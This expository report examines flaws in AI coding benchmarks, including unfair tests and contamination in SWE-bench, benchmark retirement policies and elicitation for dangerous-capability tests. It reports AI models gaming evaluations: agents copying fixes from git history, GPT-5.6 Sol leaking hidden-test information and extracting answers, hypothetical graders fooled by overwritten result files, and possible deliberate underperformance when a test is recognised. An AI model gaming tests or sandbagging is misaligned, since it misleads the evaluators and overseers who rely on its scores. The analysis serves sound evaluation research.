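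In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score well above this ceiling. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the company's system card (a report published with a model), Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed at least about 51 of the 82 that OpenAI called flawed. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's figures.

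The model may have solved the flawed tasks because it had memorized the original fixes, or because it inferred the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code. In the pylint task, for example, OpenAI thought some models might guess the right function name. The reviewers may also have been too strict. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a better model may solve the extremely difficult ones. Maintainers could check for memorization by changing a required name, in the hidden tests and the reference fix, to an equally natural one. A model that worked from the style of the code should sometimes choose the new name, while a model that had memorized the fix would keep using the old one.

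Anthropic ran a different check, described in *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same summary. A Claude model compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. Copied code and distinctive comments counted as evidence, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. Anthropic reported that the new model's gains remained however strictly it filtered out suspicious patches. This is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, and so is the rise from 77.8% to 87.3% between the two models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The check is weaker evidence that the 93.9% score is accurate, because a model that remembers one required name and writes everything else itself leaves little copied text to detect.

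The 84% ceiling is an estimate. It is too low if some of the 82 tasks are merely hard, and too high if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit also have unfair tests, which o3 could have passed by remembering a name. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95% if those errors made the tasks impossible. Mythos Preview's score fits within that range, but contamination could also have produced it.

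This uncertainty affects forecasts based on the scores. In *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. An increase in score from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the estimate from 6 to 34.4 hours. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the results "could really be anything".

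### The replacement's own faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. According to Tessl, a software company, the full benchmark has 1,865 tasks from public, held-out and commercial code. Most published scores use the public set, which has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. In its probe, OpenAI had found some contamination there, but the cases were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

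The probe looked for contamination, and OpenAI did not do a comparable audit of the tests until later. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation.

This audit used AI much more than the one in February. An automated filter read the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding product, then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which is often enough to tell whether a vague description is unfair. A researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming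 their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories. It renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". A third category, misleading prompts, covers descriptions that point a model towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. The fourth category is low-coverage tests, which check too little and let incomplete fixes pass.

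Low-coverage tests raise scores instead of lowering them, so simply subtracting every broken task gives the wrong ceiling. It would be 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. But the agents put about 30 tasks mainly in the low-coverage category, and the engineers about 69. If those tasks are left in, because a model can pass them, the ceilings become

(731 − 170) / 731 = 76.7% and (731 − 180) / 731 = 75.4%

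The two reviews' counts of broken tasks differed by 49, and almost all of that difference came from tests that were too lenient. Their counts of unfairly hard tasks were close. The top score of 80.3% is above both ceilings, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least 26 of the unfairly hard tasks. As with SWE-bench Verified, the scores alone cannot show whether it did so through memory, good guesses or some other means.

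### Answers in the commit history

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in June. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* attributes the discovery to the company Datacurve, which found that the benchmark's test environments included this history, even the later fix. An agent could look up the fix with git, the standard tool for tracking code changes.

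Models differed in how often they tried to copy. According to an account of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026), the rates were 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. These rates include failed attempts, and the talk did not specify how many runs they were based on. The fault could still have changed the rankings, since it mainly helped one company's models.

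Unlike an unfair test, this fault is easy to fix without changing the tasks. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety says it hid the project's history until grading, gave the agent a fresh copy without that history, and blocked access to GitHub. It also warns that the official test environments might still have the fault and that stronger models might find other ways around the test. Epoch AI similarly deletes the later history and disables network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

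Even with these repairs, the choice of scaffold could determine which model ranked higher. CAIS ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro with the same simple scaffold and measured 56.7% for Claude and 50.5% for GPT-5.4. The developers had reported 53.4% for Claude and 57.7% for GPT-5.4, which puts GPT-5.4 ahead.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a benchmark made by Datacurve. According to The Decoder, Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. Some of the change may be due to the end of copying, but DeepSWE also has different tasks. Datacurve, which exposed the fault in SWE-bench Pro, also had its own replacement to promote.

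### Can a competitor audit the test?

OpenAI had a commercial interest in its audits too. The Decoder noted in February that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, especially developers of open models, so OpenAI might gain by discrediting it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the top score on SWE-bench Verified at the time. OpenAI's models had also trailed on SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark in July. Mythos Preview had scored 77.8% in April, about 20 points more than OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

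The choice of tasks could also introduce a bias. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its own model, o3, struggled with them. If it had removed the flawed ones and recalculated everyone's scores, o3 would probably have gained more than a rival that had passed them. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead, but a repaired version would carry this risk.

The faults are real despite OpenAI's interest in the results. Anyone can see that the pylint tests import a function the description does not mention. OpenAI also used its own GPT-5.2 as a leading example of contamination, and its July retraction was an embarrassing admission that it had recommended a faulty test. Its interest matters more for judgements that outsiders cannot easily check, such as whether a flaw makes a task nearly impossible. OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but its 2026 reports illustrate the faults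 with examples. A full list of verdicts would address this concern better.

A more serious weakness of the February audit is that it examined only tasks o3 often failed, which would rarely include tasks whose tests accept almost any patch. In METR's review, maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests, so tests do sometimes accept patches they shouldn't. Unfair tests may therefore lower scores on SWE-bench Verified, while lenient tests and contamination may raise them. Nobody knows the size of these effects well enough to calculate a corrected score.

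The July audit looked for lenient tests only among the 286 flagged tasks. Reviewing a random sample of the other 445 would show roughly how many broken tasks the filter had missed. If engineers read 50 of them and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the 445, or about 27 tasks, were broken. The same check would work for the 362 unaudited tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

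### How the benchmarks' creators responded

In Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, two OpenAI researchers discuss the decision to stop reporting the benchmark, which one of them, Mia Glaese, helped create. Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench, takes a more favourable view of SWE-bench Verified. In the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, he wrote in April that the benchmark was "saturated at 93.9%", but that developers with lower scores still had room to improve. He regards saturation as the normal end of any benchmark, and pointed to newer tests from his team, including CodeClash and AlgoTune.

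Press's reply did not address the flawed tests. If the tests are as unfair as OpenAI thinks, a developer who raises a model's score from 84% to 94% may have improved its memory of old fixes more than its programming. In June, Press (2026) answered the charge of contamination, arguing that models do not memorise the answers because scores on such benchmarks start near zero even though the data is public. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a public test is worthless from the start, but it is less persuasive about later models. OpenAI found that several of them reproduced fixes when probed, and remembering a single name can help a model pass the narrow tests.

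### What developers report now

No single test has taken SWE-bench Verified's place. Anthropic still reported it in April, along with SWE-bench Pro, the multilingual and multimodal versions, and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Epoch AI kept it on its website with the "Flawed" label. Epoch had upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February, which raised scores significantly. Its default chart shows only results from after the upgrade, so that readers do not mistake the higher scores for progress in the models.

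The Decoder reports that OpenAI named no replacement when it gave up SWE-bench Pro, but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. LLM Reference's *AA Coding Agent Index* notes that OpenAI cited Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a combined score for several tests, when it launched GPT-5.6.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the index has since replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential check or if the agent looked up the original fix, and between 70% and 100% otherwise. The 132 tasks are not public. These rules address several known faults in SWE-bench, but the checks rely partly on an AI judge, and outsiders cannot inspect the private tasks as they could inspect pylint's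 tests. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so FrontierCode raises the same concern about commercial interest as OpenAI's audits.

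## Choosing a response and writing the criteria in advance

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, found faults, and then gave its reasons for abandoning them. A benchmark's owner could instead decide beforehand which findings will lead to which response, and publish that decision before anyone knows whose scores it will hurt. Published guidance covers why to retire a benchmark and how to announce it, but offers very few numbers.

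### Seven grounds and no thresholds

San Joaquin and colleagues use "deprecation" to mean that people should stop using all or part of a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. They list seven grounds for it:

- Saturation: the best scores are close to the ceiling.
- Contamination: models have memorised test material.
- Statistical bias: an unbalanced test rewards a shortcut. A system can do well at spotting rare anomalies by calling everything normal.
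- Annotation errors: too many reference answers are wrong. One audit found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined in MMLU.
- Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters, as with unscrambling letters to test a reasoning model.
- Invalidated assumptions: the test depends on a simplification that no longer holds. A common test of long documents has the model find a single fact, while real applications often need several.
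- Semantic drift: the meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

The list includes neither scaffolding nor test-specific tuning, although the paper mentions Meta's tuning of Llama 4 for conversational benchmarks as a case of inflated performance. The closest ground is invalidated assumptions. SPEC had assumed that matrix300 would put a load on a computer's memory, and TPC had assumed that nobody would prepare answers to TPC-D's queries. But San Joaquin and colleagues say that invalidated assumptions typically require full deprecation, which would have been excessive in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, where a second column of scores was enough.

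The process has three phases. In the assessment phase, the owner regularly checks whether any of the grounds apply and which parts of the benchmark are still sound. In the reporting phase, the owner writes a document that gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. In the notification phase, the owner posts a notice wherever it published the benchmark, marks the benchmark in catalogues much as journals mark retracted papers, and writes to users whose evaluations may no longer be valid. If the owner has disappeared or refuses to act, a government body or industry panel can do all this, but it should allow appeals. The paper suggests the European Union's AI Office for this role.

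San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately omit thresholds because they want each decision to guide later ones, as in case law. But good reasons and a clear notice may not be enough, as their own example shows. Their partly fictional notice withdraws flawed tasks in the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. Three months after that date, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, and five months later it withdrew its support for Verified's replacement. An owner should have someone audit a replacement before recommending it, though the framework does not require this.

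### Retirement without a score

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) divide a benchmark's life into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria on a scale from 0 to 15, where an average of 10 indicates a reasonably good benchmark. The averages were 10.7 for design, 6.1 for implementation, 10.1 for documentation and 9.7 for maintenance.

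The researchers did not score retirement because they reasoned that they could not assess it for benchmarks still in use, or predict whether developers would meet any criteria they set. That is true of the retirement itself, but an outsider can easily check whether a plan exists. SPEC's notice would pass because it gives the dates when SPEC will stop accepting 2017 results and retire the suites.

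A well-made benchmark needs a plan as much as a poor one does. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0 in *BetterBench*, twice MMLU's 5.5. By May 2026, GPQA was the main example of a saturated test in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*

Readers also have no reliable place to look up whether a benchmark is still in good standing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public catalogue of results on 635 benchmarks, with a field that can mark a benchmark as maintained, deprecated or superseded. Developers fill in this field voluntarily, so a blank could mean that the benchmark is fine or that its owner has forgotten about it.

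### Turning saturation into a number

Saturation is the easiest of the seven grounds to measure. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, created an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error one would expect in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, SE is the standard error of the difference between them, and S is the saturation index. S is near 1 when the top models' scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

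The standard error depends on the number of tasks, n. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the results:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

This choice makes a large difference. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, the best model scores 82% and the fifth-best scores 78%. The formula gives a standard error of 12.6 points and an index of 0.90, which is very high saturation. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points and an index of 0.13, which is low.

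The paper's sensitivity check showed the same problem. When the researchers switched to the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' ranking changed much less (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for deciding which benchmarks to look at first than for a rule such as "retire at 0.7". A benchmark with 400 tasks and scores around 80% would reach 0.7 whenever its top five models were within about 7.5 points of each other.

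Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 in the very high category. They then looked for features that went with saturation:

- Age: saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included other features.
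- Size: the other consistent predictor was the number of tasks, with larger tests less saturated. Some of this is built into the formula, because more tasks mean a smaller standard error and therefore a lower index.
- Private test sets: these did not seem to help, but the sample had only four private benchmarks against 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%.
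- Expert curation: benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of comparable age. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so there cannot have been many close comparisons.

The finding on private tests is the most likely to mislead a benchmark owner. Even if it is correct, it is about saturation, but the main reason to keep tasks private is to prevent contamination.

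### Why the index cannot detect inflation

The index uses only two scores and the number of tasks, so it can't show whether points came from memory or ability. If all the leading models have memorised the same 40 answers, their scores rise together and the gap between them hardly changes.

A leak that helps only one model can make the benchmark look less saturated. In the example with 400 tasks, suppose the leader memorises the answers to 40 tasks it used to fail, so its score rises from 82% to 92%. The index falls from 0.90 to 0.20, from very high saturation to low, so an owner who relied on the index would keep the test because of the leak.

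Scores can also bunch because a test is too hard for current models, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The index does not distinguish this from saturation, because it has no independent estimate of the ceiling. In conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite ARC-AGI-1 as a benchmark where stagnation ended after a technical breakthrough. A rule based only on the index could lead to such a test being retired shortly before it became useful.

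Another measure, the *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), combines three component scores. It was checked against a group of benchmarks widely regarded as saturated. But benchmarks were put in this group for several reasons, including ceiling effects and suspected leaks, so the check does not show that the index can distinguish ceiling effects from leaks.

### Matching the response to the fault

An owner who knows what is wrong can choose among the five responses. The less drastic ones usually do less damage to the record of how scores have changed over the years.

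| Response | Fault it suits | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A known fault of uncertain size | Continues, with a warning |
| Split | Scores that depend heavily on the scaffold, or a test that mixes two kinds of work | Old scores belong in only one of the new rankings |
| Repair | Faulty tasks or graders | Continues if the owner can recalculate old scores |
| Replace | Leaked, overfitted or saturated tasks | Breaks, unless someone runs older systems on the new tasks |
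| Retire | A task that no longer matters, or faults that cost too much to fix | Ends |

A warning label is easy to add and discards no results, but it does not correct any scores. Readers of Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified will see the warning there, but someone who sees the score in a company's announcement probably won't. Labels work best when the audience is small and expert, or when the fault is too minor to change the conclusions people draw.

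Repairing a benchmark preserves the trend in its scores only if the owner has kept each system's result on every task. Suppose two systems each pass 100 of 200 tasks, and an audit then finds 20 faulty tasks. One system passed 4 of the faulty tasks and the other passed 14. Without the faulty tasks, the scores are 96 out of 180 (53.3%) and 86 out of 180 (47.8%), so the tie becomes a lead of more than five points. The owner can recalculate every old score this way without running anything again. To correct a grader instead of dropping the task, the owner also needs the systems' original answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish task-by-task results.

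Replacing a benchmark usually breaks the trend in scores, since 60% on the new tasks may represent more or less ability than 60% on the old ones. The owner can partly link the two sets of scores by running several older systems on both benchmarks. This should be done early, because outsiders can't run old models once companies withdraw them. The link is reliable only over the range of ability that the older systems cover.

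### What to build next

A new set of similar questions may not last long. Epoch AI argues that the classic recipe for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. In that recipe, the tasks are text-only, they take an expert a few hours at most, a program can mark the answers easily, and human experts do better than AI systems. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features:

- Text only: in an informal test, Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the instructions that first used each part. The best models scored around 40% in May 2026.
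- Short tasks: a benchmark could have a system play a long run of card games and see whether it improves, or build a compiler as good as the ones programmers use.
- Easy marking: AI systems could enter contests where people already judge one another's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.
- Human superiority: a benchmark could use mathematical problems that nobody has solved but whose solutions a computer can check, or optimisation problems that have no perfect score.

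These are good remedies for saturation, though they require more time and money per task, but they don't fix inflation. SPEC's scores had no ceiling either, and compiler writers still made matrix300 run several times faster. Longer tasks may make inflation worse because they give the scaffold more to do. Epoch AI also thinks that reasoning tests still have a role, since a system may fail at a long practical job because it could not reason through one of the steps.

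### A policy with numbers

Suppose the owner of a new coding benchmark collects 800 tasks, publishes 400 chosen at random and hides the others. Every six months, it runs the five leading entries on both sets, along with each developer's previous entry. Before the first result comes in, it publishes three rules:

1. If the transfer ratio, calculated from the entries' average gains, is below 0.5 in two consecutive reviews, the owner will report scaffolds separately. One ranking will use a common scaffold and the other will use the developers' own.
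2. If scores with the common scaffold then rise by at least 5 points in a year, while the same systems gain less than 1 point on the hidden tasks, the owner will replace the public tasks.
3. If the share of defective tasks is larger than the score difference people are interpreting, the owner will suspend the ranking until it has repaired the tasks.

These thresholds are illustrative. No study shows that 0.5 is a better cutoff than 0.4 or 0.6, and an owner would have to choose figures that suit the benchmark's size and purpose.

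In March, the leading entries have gained an average of 12 points on the public tasks and 5 on the hidden ones, a ratio of 0.42. In September, the gains are 10 and 4 points, a ratio of 0.40. The owner splits the ranking. Over the next year, the average score with the common scaffold rises from 70% to 78% on the public tasks, but only from 58% to 58.5% on the hidden ones. The developers' scaffolds can't have caused this difference, so the models have probably learned the public tasks in training, and the owner replaces those tasks. If the hidden scores had risen by 7 points instead, the scaffolds would have been the likely cause of the earlier inflation, and the owner could have kept the tasks.

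The first rule requires two reviews because a single review could easily give the wrong result. For one entry with a true ratio of 0.7 and a gain of 12 points on the public tasks, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.2 if about a fifth of the tasks in each set change from fail to pass or back. The estimate would then fall below 0.5 by chance in about one review in six. If the errors were independent, this would happen in two consecutive reviews only about 3% of the time. The real figure would be somewhat higher because both reviews use the same hidden tasks, but averaging over five entries would lower it.

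The third rule follows from arithmetic. If 5% of the tasks are defective, they can account for at most 5 points of the difference between two systems, and only if one system passes all of them and the other passes none. A lead of more than 5 points must come partly from sound tasks.

For SWE-bench Verified, the rule's outcome would have depended on which audit the owner believed. OpenAI counted 82 flawed tasks (16.4%), so the owner would have suspended the ranking, because people were trying to interpret a rise of only six points. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, so the owner would have kept the ranking at the low end of that range and suspended it at the high end. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months, more than even the highest estimate of flawed tasks (34.1%). Flawed tasks alone could not have produced that rise, though they could easily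 have changed the order of the leading models.

The rule is strict because it assumes the worst case. The owner could relax it if task-by-task results were available. If two systems differ on only 10 of the 82 flawed tasks, those tasks account for at most 2 points of the gap between their scores.

### Fixed rules or judgement

Once an owner publishes a threshold, people can game it. A developer who wanted to prevent a split could hold back their most specialised scaffold until after a review. The owner could cheat more easily, either by choosing hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones, which would push the transfer ratio towards 1, or by stopping audits, so that the known share of defective tasks never grew. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues had the same worry about their own checklist, and ask benchmark developers not to update the date of their last code check without checking the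 code.

Rules also cover only the faults that their writers anticipated. Few people drafting a policy for SWE-bench Pro would have mentioned fixes hidden in the commit history. And a rule can penalize the wrong party. If SPEC had promised to reject any compiler that made one program five times faster, it would have rejected compilers that used cache blocking, when the better response was to drop matrix300.

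Owners who rely on judgement often put off using it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. All five knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his own, and he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One of them had meant to, but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using the benchmark. Interviews with five people, recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, can't show how common this is, but their reasons (too little time, money and feedback) would apply to many academic benchmarks.

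Users can also be slow to give up a benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* cites RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet it remained in wide use beyond 2024. San Joaquin and colleagues add that owners may want to protect their reputations and earlier work, and that AI companies have little reason to give up a test on which they look good.

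Companies have a reason to drop a test on which they look bad. OpenAI was behind on both coding benchmarks when it dropped them, and readers couldn't know whether it would have looked as hard for faults, or acted as fast, if it had been ahead. That would have mattered much less if the benchmark's owner had published a rule for retiring it a year earlier.

One way to prevent delay is to leave the decision to a formula. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one score and weights each by discrimination × coverage × recency. A benchmark that separates models well (0.9) but has results for few models (0.2), most of them old (0.3), gets a weight of only 0.054. As the top models converge on a benchmark, its weight falls towards zero without its owner having to admit that it is finished, and its old results stay on record. But the formula has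 the same weakness as the saturation index, since a leak that spreads the scores out would raise a benchmark's weight. Companies could also lower a benchmark's weight by no longer reporting results on it, which would reduce its coverage.

It would be better if the rule required the owner to make a decision but let the owner choose which one. When a threshold is crossed, the owner would have, say, 60 days to publish the evidence and choose a response. If it did nothing, the response named in the policy would take effect. The owner could depart from the policy, or act on a fault that the policy did not mention, but it would have to explain why and release the list of affected tasks. Developers would then gain less by gaming the threshold, because the owner could act before it was crossed. Someone other than the owner should choose the hidden tasks and carry out the audits, since the owner could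 manipulate those parts of the policy most easily.

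## Tests for dangerous capabilities: when a better scaffold reveals the risk

Someone testing whether a model can break into computer networks has good reason to count points that come from a developer's specialised scaffold, even though the owner of a coding benchmark has good reason to discount them. The tester wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and attackers can build scaffolds too.

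Developers use dangerous-capability tests as rule-out evaluations, in which a low score is evidence that a model lacks the capability. They set an alarm level beforehand and may release a model without extra safeguards if it stays below that level. This reasoning holds only if the evaluators tried about as hard to draw out the capability as an attacker would.

### An alarm level of 20%

Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if its model solves 20% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. With a plain scaffold, the model solves 24 (12%). An engineer then spends three weeks on a scaffold that keeps notes on each target, retries failed commands and supplies common security tools. With this scaffold, the model solves 62 (31%).

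On a leaderboard, people would want to know how much of the 19-point gain carries over to other tasks. Here the developer can no longer rule the capability out, whether or not the gain carries over, because if one engineer could build the scaffold in three weeks from public tools, a competent attacker could too. The 12% score was accurate for the model with the plain scaffold, but it would have been falsely reassuring.

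Even very narrow tuning can matter. Suppose most of the gain came from several pages of notes on one brand of web server, and the new scaffold hardly helps against other servers. A benchmark owner would call most of that gain inflation, but the developer should still treat the result as evidence of a limited danger, because an attacker can choose victims who use that brand.

Some gains mislead even in this kind of test, because an attacker could not repeat them against a real target:

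- Leaked answers: the model remembers the published solution to a practice puzzle. (If it remembers a published flaw in real software, that is a useful skill for an attacker, since many owners are slow to install fixes.)
- Fooled graders: the agent overwrites the file that records its result and never breaks in.
- Hints unavailable outside the test: the task description names the faulty file, which an attacker would have to find.

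Suppose the engineer reads through the 62 successes and finds that the model recalled 14 answers and fooled the grader on another 12 tasks. That leaves 36 genuine successes, or 18%, just below the alarm level. This result doesn't show that the model is safe, because the model might have solved some of those 26 tasks properly if the shortcuts had not existed, and four more successes would bring it to the alarm level of 40. The developer should repair the tasks and run them again.

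Graders that reject correct answers are also more harmful here than on a leaderboard, because they make a model look less capable and therefore safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an evaluation on 45 of the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a threshold of 50%. The model solved 21.24 tasks on average, just under the 22.5 required. If as few as three of the 45 tasks had tests that no fair solution could pass, the model solved more than half of the remaining 42. The result had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already adopted the precautions linked to that threshold.

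### How much elicitation can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put the gains from prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning into a common unit. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an enhancement is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the original model and C′ is the amount needed to train a model that matches the enhanced one without the enhancement. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

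Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to enhance a model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from the papers that introduced each technique, whose authors had an incentive to pick tests on which it did well. Developers have also built several of these techniques into their models since 2023, so scaffolds may not produce the same gains today.

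Results from 2026 vary widely. The largest gain in the Opus 4.6 card is in speeding up a kernel, a small program that does one of the core calculations in AI training. The model's best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and 40 hours for a 300-fold one, so changing the scaffold raised the model's best result from less than a working day of expert work to more than a working week.

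Both figures are the best of several attempts, so luck played some part. Claude Opus 4.5, the older model, had reached 252-fold with the standard scaffold. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold. The result with the experimental scaffold was thus an early indication of what a later model would do without it.

Prompting Opus 4.6 to write its own tests first and use its tools more than 100 times raised its score on SWE-bench Verified only slightly, from 80.8% to 81.4%. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 57.5% with a common scaffold and 64.7% with OpenAI's own.

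In a biology trial with Mythos Preview, a scaffold with more tools made almost no difference. The task was to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. PhD biologists using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the model working alone in the scaffold averaged 4.0. The comparison is rough because there were only five runs without a biologist, but it gives no sign that a better scaffold would have brought the model near Anthropic's alarm level of 1.8.

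A scaffold may raise a score by half a point, or it may more than double it, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction to a score from a plain scaffold. They have to try strong elicitation on the test in question.

### What counts as trying hard

METR elicits a model's abilities on one set of tasks and scores it on another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, looks for cheating and checks that the model had a large enough token budget. METR also publishes an example protocol for other evaluators, with advice on allowing for abilities that their elicitation may have missed.

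The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers must establish a baseline, run a pilot study, prevent leaks between practice and test data, fix obvious failures and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They must also report attempts that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, AISI invited outsiders to license performance-improving scaffolds to it so that it could test "the full extent" of what AI systems could do.

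Developers have an advantage because they can test a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic does this, and it reports the highest score that any version of the model achieved during development. Picking the best of many results inflates the score, which would be a problem on a leaderboard, but in a rule-out evaluation it errs on the side of caution because a higher score is closer to the alarm level.

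The number of attempts allowed should depend on the attack. Anthropic counts a hacking task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 tries. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass such a task with probability

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

That figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it is much too high for one who will be locked out after the first failure.

None of this effort guarantees that a low score is accurate, since a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly.

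### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who elicit a model's capabilities well may still be unable to interpret the result, as METR found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success.

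The difficulty was that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these runs:

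| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is unsuitable because an agent that finds the expected answer has not done the work the task represents. (It has shown some skill at finding security flaws, which is worth reporting separately.) The 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, since the model might have been able to complete the tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work, so it rules out very little.

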